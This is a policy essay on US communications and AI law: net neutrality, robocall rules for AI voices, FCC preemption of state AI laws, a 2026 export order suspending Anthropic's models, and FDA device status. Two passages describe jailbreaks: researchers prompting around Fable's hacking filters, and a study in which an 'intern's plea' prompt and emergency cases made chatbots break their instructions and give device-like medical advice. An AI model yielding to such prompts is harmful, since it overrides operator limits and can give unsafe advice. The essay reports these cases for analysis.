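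The FCC then wrote formal rules under section 706 of the 1996 Act, which directs it to encourage the spread of advanced communications. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit agreed that section 706 gave the agency some power over broadband companies. It also found reasonable the FCC's argument that open access encourages new online services, which increase demand for broadband and so encourage companies to build better networks. But the court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they required broadband companies to serve everyone on equal terms, as common carriers do. The Act forbids the FCC to treat a company as a common carrier when it is selling an information service. The court upheld only the rule requiring companies to disclose how they manage traffic.

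### Three reversals in ten years

After *Verizon*, the FCC had to change broadband's legal category if it wanted to ban blocking. In its 2015 order, it argued that broadband was no longer the single package of services it had described in 2002. Subscribers now got their email from Google, stored their files with other companies, and paid a broadband provider to carry data to and from those services. Providers still supplied DNS and caching, which keeps copies of popular pages close to users, but the FCC treated both as tools for running a network, which the Act excludes from its definition of an information service. The FCC also used a power Congress had given it in 1996 to waive most common-carrier rules, including those on prices.

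The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016. The Supreme Court had already found the Act ambiguous in *Brand X*, so the judges asked only whether the FCC's account of what customers bought was reasonable.

In December 2017, after the presidency changed hands, the FCC returned to the earlier category. It now treated DNS and caching as essential parts of the product and argued that common-carrier status had discouraged investment. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit gave the new classification the same deference it had given the opposite one. Judge Patricia Millett agreed only because *Brand X* bound her, and wrote that the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service".

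The 2017 order also barred states from adopting their own net neutrality rules, but the court struck that part down. When the FCC gave up its common-carrier power over broadband, it also gave up the authority it needed to override the states. California later enforced its own net neutrality law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2022.

The 2024 order restored common-carrier status again. Two months later the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided for itself what the Act meant. The Act defines an information service as offering "a capability" for activities such as "retrieving" information "via telecommunications". Someone who watches a film on Netflix retrieves it from Netflix's computers. The FCC argued that Netflix provided that capability and the broadband company only carried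 the data. The judges held that the broadband company offered its customers the capability too, which made broadband an information service, and wrote that *Loper Bright* allowed them to "end the FCC's vacillations". The main groups defending the rules chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

Federal bans on blocking were in force for about five of the 23 years between the first ruling and the last. The latest ruling is more stable than the earlier ones but not obviously right. In 2005, three justices thought the opposite reading of the Act was the best one. The Sixth Circuit's reading is also hard to limit to internet access, because an ordinary telephone line also lets a caller retrieve information, such as a recorded weather forecast. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question without deferring to the commission, so a future commission could try again in another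 appeals court, though it would start at a disadvantage.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

*Loper Bright* began when herring fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute did not clearly settle who should pay, and the lower courts had deferred to the fisheries agency's reading of it. Chief Justice John Roberts based his majority opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a single best meaning and that judges must find it themselves.

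Agencies still have some room to interpret statutes. Judges may give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term or set "reasonable" requirements, and courts then mainly check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to give any AI regulator this kind of discretion. Decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

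When an agency extends an old statute to a new technology, its interpretation nearly always comes long after the statute was passed, so judges are unlikely to give it much weight. If the agency ever disclaimed authority over the technology, opponents will quote the disclaimer. Once a court settles what a term means, the agency can no longer revise that meaning when the technology changes again, as it could under *Brand X*. Courts also do not defer to agencies that reinterpret a statute to reduce their own powers.

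The FDA's changes to device law look safer by this standard than the FCC's changes to broadband, because Congress wrote the main ones into the statute and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The FDA would be more vulnerable in court if it declared a general-purpose chatbot a medical device on the grounds that many people ask it about their symptoms. A judge would then decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the developer intended that use.

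### Telephone duties that lasted

During the same period the FCC extended several telephone duties to internet calling, and those duties have survived. In early 2005 a Houston teenager whose parents had been shot found that the family's Vonage internet phone service could not reach 911. That May the FCC gave internet phone companies 120 days to start sending emergency calls, with the caller's location, to the right local call centre.

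The FCC described the companies by what they did, which was sell real-time voice calls over a broadband connection to and from ordinary telephone numbers. It did not decide whether internet calling was telecommunications or an information service, and it has never formally classified services like Vonage's. The order cited the FCC's ancillary power and a provision that gave it control over telephone numbering and 911. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2006, and Congress wrote the duty into law in 2008.

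The FCC extended wiretapping duties and contributions to the fund that subsidises rural and low-income telephone service to internet calling in a similar way. A 1994 law let it apply the wiretapping duties to any service that was "a replacement for a substantial portion" of local telephone service. The 1996 Act let it collect money for the fund from any provider of interstate telecommunications, whether or not the provider was a common carrier. Courts upheld both extensions, though they rejected the FCC's net neutrality rules in the years that followed. In each case the FCC could rely on a provision Congress had written that depended on what a company did.

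The drafting was probably not the only reason these duties lasted. Few companies wanted to argue that their customers should be unable to call an ambulance, whereas net neutrality limited how some of the country's largest companies could earn money. The 911 order also required one specific thing, and anyone could test whether a company had done it. The comparison therefore doesn't prove a functional definition would have saved the net neutrality rules. But the FCC did not need to decide how to classify internet calling before requiring companies to connect emergency calls.

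### The 2012 treaty conference

Governments have had a similar dispute over the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty overseen by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that began as a telegraph union in 1865. Governments agreed the 1988 version mainly to settle how national telephone networks would connect and how their operators would pay each other. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise it. Russia and several other states proposed provisions giving governments an explicit role in managing the internet, then withdrew them. The final text still contained new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, along with a non-binding resolution on the internet. Opponents feared that governments would use the article on bulk messages to justify inspecting what people sent. Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed. The United States,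 Japan, India and most European countries were among the 55 that did not. The 1988 version still governs relations with countries that never accepted the new one.

A better definition would not have prevented this split, because the ITU's constitution already defines telecommunication as sending signs, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or other electromagnetic systems, which easily covers internet traffic. The governments that refused to sign mainly objected to a larger role for a body where only states vote, when companies and engineers' associations run most of the internet. No court could settle the dispute, and a later ITU expert group failed to agree on whether to revise the treaty again.

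### AI voices and the robocall law

The FCC faced a much easier legal question when callers began using AI-generated voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand, the call is for an emergency, or the FCC has exempted it. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In February the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act.

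USTelecom, the telephone industry's trade association, welcomed the decision in its *Statement on FCC AI Robocalls Ruling*. So did the consumer group Public Citizen, whose president urged every agency to apply its existing laws to AI in the same way. But he added in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that the ruling would not be enough to protect elections. The 1991 Act covers telephone calls, so somebody who posts the same fake voice in an online video does not break it.

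A judge who gave the FCC no deference would probably still agree that a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The ruling mattered less to the New Hampshire case. In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against the person allegedly behind the calls and a $2 million fine against a company accused of breaking its robocall rules, according to the FCC's *Commissioner Gomez Approves Enforcement and National Security Proposals* (2024). The larger fine was for faking the caller ID with intent to defraud, and the smaller one was for failing to verify the caller properly. Both rules would have applied even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The FCC had cited one of the companies involved for illegal prerecorded advertising calls in 2003, according to Fortune (2024).

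In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* explains that the FCC treats text messages as a type of call. Since *McLaughlin*, however, some trial judges have decided that a text is not a telephone call under part of the Act.

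### The 2026 request for an exemption

The FCC can also keep its reading of "artificial" and exempt some callers from the consent rule. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the agency to let callers use a prerecorded or AI voice in noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior consent. The group called this a waiver, but the agency pointed out in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) that the petition also sought an exemption from the statute.

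The exemption would cover all political callers, not just Club for Growth. It would carry the conditions that already apply to political calls to home landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Callers could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list.

Club for Growth argued that the current rules restrict political speech, and that AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Its president wanted political calls to be treated like calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls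 before midterms* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology accepted that other laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would remain but thought the change would weaken a major deterrent.

The Supreme Court partly answered the argument about speech in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Political callers had asked it to strike down the consent rule because Congress had exempted calls collecting government debts. The Court agreed that favouring one kind of message was unconstitutional, but it removed the exemption and left the rule in place for everyone. An exemption for political messages could face the same objection.

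The reply period closed on October 19. As of October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections, the FCC had not ruled. The Associated Press had reported that a decision could come in late October.

### A disclosure standard for AI models

In December 2025 the White House gave the FCC a task much further from telephones. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. A week later the chairman, Brendan Carr, told a Senate committee that the agency would open the proceeding and that he was "open-minded" about the result. Gomez told the committee that the FCC's authority was "very dubious" because the Communications Act does not mention AI and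 Congress has not passed a federal AI framework. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) reported both statements.

The main obstacle is the pair of categories from 1996. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". A chatbot takes a question and returns new text, so it does nearly everything on the Act's list of information-service functions, including processing and generating information. The law firm DWT (2025) concluded that AI would most naturally count as an information service, which it thinks the FCC has no authority to regulate.

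The FCC's own victories over broadband make this harder for Carr. Even the 2024 order, which he opposed, treated online services such as Netflix and Google as information services, and the Sixth Circuit noted that everyone agreed on this. Under *Mozilla*, an agency that cannot regulate an activity cannot override state rules on it either. Carr, who also voted for the 2017 order, would now have to persuade judges that an Act which gives the FCC so little power over internet access gives it power over the models people use online.

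The FCC's 2017 order required broadband companies to disclose how they manage traffic, even though it classified broadband as an information service. The FCC relied on a provision about removing obstacles that small businesses face in both telecommunications and information services, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Mozilla*. The FCC might try a similar argument for AI models, but the provision is a weak basis for regulating the largest developers. The same decision struck down the order's ban on state laws, so a power to require disclosure would not by itself let the FCC stop states from requiring more.

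### The section 253 theory

The FCC had raised another possible source of authority before the executive order. In September 2025, as part of Carr's "Build America" programme to speed up network construction, it opened an inquiry into state and local rules that delay telephone and broadband lines. In one paragraph, it asked whether state laws limiting the use of AI could fall under section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service.

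The theory is that telecommunications companies increasingly need AI to run their networks, so a state that restricts AI may be restricting telecommunications service. The trade group INCOMPAS told the FCC that companies use AI for tasks such as spam detection, call routing and customer service. The US Chamber of Commerce cited its use in managing and repairing networks.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected in the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025). Two of them were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). They argued that telephone companies use AI, and that using software does not make it a telecommunications service. They added that the FCC had not defined AI, and that its theory would let it stop a state court from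 disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. They listed state laws on deepfakes, scams and rents set by algorithm, which have little to do with building a telephone network. They also cited court decisions that section 253 applies only when a state rule actually prevents a company from providing service, or comes close to doing so.

The FCC had a fair point about some laws, since section 253 would be a natural basis for challenging a state law that forbade telephone companies to use software to route calls. But the attorneys general are right about most state AI laws. A law requiring a developer to publish its safety tests, for example, does not stop anyone from selling telephone service. Section 253 also only removes state rules, and gives the FCC no power to replace them with a disclosure standard for AI models.

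Privacy and media groups made a similar case against the inquiry, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) repeated its objections in January. By then the argument had also appeared in the FCC's parallel proceeding on wireless networks, where *Docket 25 276 Reply Comments* (2026) applies it to the section of the Act on where companies may put antennas.

### Where the proceedings stand

The FCC has 90 days to open the proceeding on AI disclosure after the Commerce Department publishes its list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list was due on March 11, 2026, but had not appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so the 90 days had not begun. The comment period on the section 253 question closed in December 2025, and the FCC is still processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission inquiry into state and local requirements*.

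At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comment on its proposed statement. Under the commission's theory, a law like Colorado's AI Act gives way where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission, like the president, has no power to preempt state law.

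Congress may take the question away from both agencies. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whose own bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, objects to the three-year limit on state action in the federal proposal because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reported his remark, made at a panel on December 1, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

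## Can controls on goods reach a hosted model? US export law in June 2026

Before the FCC could regulate broadband, it had to choose a legal category for it, and opponents could then fight that choice in court for years. The Commerce Department can act much faster under export law, because its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can write to a single company and require a licence immediately. It did this to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, and within hours nobody could use the company's two most capable models. It was much less clear whether export law covered people who only used those models over the internet.

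### Lists, end uses and private letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to them, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, but most items can go to most places without a licence.

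An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items in technical detail and gives each type a number. A listed item may need a licence depending on its destination. Other rules depend on the customer, so an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item if the buyer is, for example, a Chinese military intelligence service. These rules resemble the catch-all controls that the Australia Group adopted for chemical exports.

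BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, as exporters call it, saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it wrote a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

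The regulations also cover deemed exports. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Universities, research laboratories and computer companies often need licences for this kind of sharing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, but not when the recipient is a US citizen, a permanent resident or one of certain protected people. The rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

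### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about this, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

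On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

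Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had never needed to know its users' nationality and could not reliably check it in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover.

### Two accounts of the danger

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, summarises a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, in which the export order was a last resort. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that the bypass could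 make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The government also thought Anthropic had given access to Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had seen only a narrow technique, asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. The company argued that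 no leading developer could release anything if regulators recalled every model with a narrow bypass.

By the end of the month Anthropic had tested its explanation. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the company's first statement did not mention. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

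These tests are good evidence that withdrawing Fable denied attackers little they could not get elsewhere. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives told Lutnick that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. Officials had to guess in a few days what a skilled attacker might get out of it with the same technique. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a bypass that reached those abilities would have been serious. Anthropic did not mention the government's request to pause in its June 12 statement.

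### From a worldwide ban to a list of partners

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else still had no access to Mythos, and Fable remained unavailable.

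The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that officials had protected national security in just two weeks.

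The Commerce Department acted faster than most regulators in this history. The FDA took months to get the Therac-25 out of routine use, and the FCC took nine years to let customers plug in their own modems. But the department did not say what conditions a model had to meet to avoid an order or have one lifted. Axios could not tell exactly how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked about this on June 18. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what would persuade it to withdraw the order. A regulator with published criteria would have answered most of these questions before it acted.

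The lack of criteria also made it hard to rule out retaliation against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts do not prove retaliation, since Amazon's warning concerned Fable, but the government could easily have addressed the suspicion by publishing a test and applying it to every developer.

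### Is an answer an export?

When somebody uses Fable, the model runs in a data centre and the user receives text. The user never gets the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable answers a user.

| Who receives what | An export on the usual reading? | Licence needed under the June 12 order? |
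| --- | --- | --- |
| An office in London receives a copy of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic engineer on a US work visa works with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
| A customer in Paris asks the model a question | No | Yes |
| A German student in Boston asks the model a question | No | Yes |
| An American in Boston asks the model a question | No | No |

Rozenshtein considers three things the department might have been trying to control. The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would not affect customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might include the people needed to repair the filters.

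The department might instead be controlling dangerous answers. Technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user in Brazil, the code might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad. This reading avoids the question of whether using a model counts as receiving it. But it covers very few answers, since most, such as a recipe or a summary of a novel, would need no licence.

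Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the order also did not identify any controlled item whose production or use required the models. Rozenshtein thinks the department could still defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The ban's legality would then depend on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

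The broadest reading is that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export, but the department's own rules are against it. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, rewrote the definition of a "release", the event that makes a conversation or a look at a machine count as an export. It explains that a foreigner's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything, and someone who sees a machine briefly has not necessarily learned how to build it.

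Under the 2016 rule, giving a foreigner a password to a database of controlled designs needs the same licence as handing over the designs, if the giver knows that it will lead to their release. The government could argue that a login to Fable is similar, but that login lets the user put questions to the model without giving access to its weights or source code.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had already advised companies that letting someone use a program on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on this advice and that the opinions were still on the agency's website in June.

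The exclusion of object code makes the order look even stranger for foreigners inside the United States. An American company can usually give a German student in Boston a machine-readable copy of a controlled program without making a deemed export. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to let the same student send a question to a program that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The exclusion does not cover users abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export. For them, the argument is only that Anthropic sends answers and keeps the program.

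### The distillation argument

Commerce's best reply may be that a user can learn a great deal about a model from its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If a developer can reproduce much of a model from enough answers, giving access might amount to giving away the technology.

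Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with the example of object code. A skilled engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for a hosted model but not for an ordinary program.

This is a strong reply, although the comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier than reverse engineering. Distillation is also a poor justification for the order, because it would support limits on customers who send millions of queries but not a ban on every foreign user. The dispute in June was about hacking, and Lutnick did not cite distillation.

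Rozenshtein found the department's legal position plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter's text, calls treating a chat as a release of the model "a considerable stretch". The essay's view is the better one under the regulations as they stood. The order was most defensible as applied to foreign employees who could access the weights, but the department exempted those employees two weeks later.

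### A listing that nobody enforced

The control list already had an entry for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. The entry covers "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it excludes models whose weights developers publish for anyone to download.

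In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not complete a formal repeal, and its published regulations still contained a section on model weights in April 2026. After a ruling by GAO, the congressional watchdog, the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that the rule remained legally in effect and that they might face some risk if the government later decided to enforce it.

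Enforcing the old entry would not have kept foreigners from using Fable, since the weights never left the country, but it would have given companies a public description of what the government was controlling. The export rules also create an odd incentive to publish weights. They do not cover software that anyone may freely copy, so a developer that published its weights could fall outside them. Anthropic, which kept its weights and could monitor or cut off its users, received the order.

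### The powers behind the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in that section.

The other is a rule on military intelligence, which allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern. But the order also applied to customers in countries the rule does not name, such as Canada, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule so widely.

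Sanctions law is a possible alternative to export controls, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The Harvard essay concludes that no single law clearly supports what the government did. Congress has given several agencies power over parts of the problem, but none has clear authority over foreign use of an American model.

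### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the threat of sudden disruption.

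Legion might not have won. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but it might not have helped Legion, because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 export law exempts the department's decisions from most of that act. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had plainly exceeded the statute, which is harder than showing that another reading was better.

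Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and got its models back in less than three weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find cooperation faster than litigation. But because Anthropic did not sue, no court has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

### Remote use in Congress and at BIS

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by export law. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency already has.

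BIS later took a more conventional approach to chips. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in data centres outside China. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

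The rule limits remote use of chips by controlling the chips themselves. Somebody has to ship them to the data centre, and BIS can attach conditions to them as it would to a machine tool. When a model stays on Anthropic's American servers, there is no such shipment to license. BIS can therefore regulate much of the remote use of chips under familiar rules, but it would need a new statute or a strained definition to do the same for models.

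### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so officials can look for dangerous hacking abilities and other threats to national security. The order says it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

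Developers had good reason to doubt this after June 12. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had limited it at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the arrangement, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction and guarantee access to the courts.

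The administration reportedly finished the details of the review in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress. In early November it was still refusing to release information about them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer can decline the review, but would then release its model without knowing what might prompt a letter from the Commerce Department.

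BIS could supply part of the missing standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests using the control list's temporary category, where the agency places new items while it decides how to classify them. BIS could use that category to describe the model abilities that concern it, and every developer could test its models against the same description. That would make the government's decisions more predictable, but it would not settle whether a foreigner who asks a model a question has received an export.

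## Who answers for a model with no declared use?

Under American law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can let its customers decide what to use it for. The company may warn people in its terms not to rely on the model for medical advice, but people ask for it anyway. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can use a person's medical records, and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health.

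### Testing chatbots against the FDA's criteria

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general chatbots would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates when it comes from medical software. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Their opening prompt told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it therefore had to stay within the criteria for non-device software. It could offer information and recommendations to a professional, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction, especially in an emergency.

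Each model then received three requests in turn. The first was about preventive care for an imaginary patient, and the second about an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model break its rules. Its writer posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, then repeated everything with a longer prompt containing 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance.

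| Request | GPT-4 answers that crossed the line | Llama-3 answers that crossed the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency, with either prompt | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Intern's plea, short prompt | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Intern's plea, long prompt | 17 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

In four of the preventive care runs, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. The emergency results matter more, because nobody had to trick the models. GPT-4 broke its instructions every time someone described an emergency, and 48 examples of the rules did not change the overall rate.

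Weissman and colleagues list aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for an allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose, yet they judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to accept, because aspirin does nothing for an overdose and can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

The study tested two models that are now old, with 25 answers for each request. Newer models may follow such instructions better. The FDA has since relaxed the guidance that the researchers used, but it still regulates software for urgent decisions, so the emergency answers would probably still count as medical device output.

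None of this made GPT-4 a medical device, because that status depends on the maker's intended use, which Weissman and colleagues deliberately set aside to see what the models would do. Their results show that a chatbot can do a device's work without its maker claiming that it does. They also show a problem for companies that want authorisation, because the FDA authorises a device for a stated use, but a model cleared to advise on sepsis would still answer a question about a stroke. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new kind of authorisation for general decision support, or a review of the company instead of the product. The FDA tried reviewing companies in its Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that this approach would need new legislation.

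### Health chatbots and therapy bots

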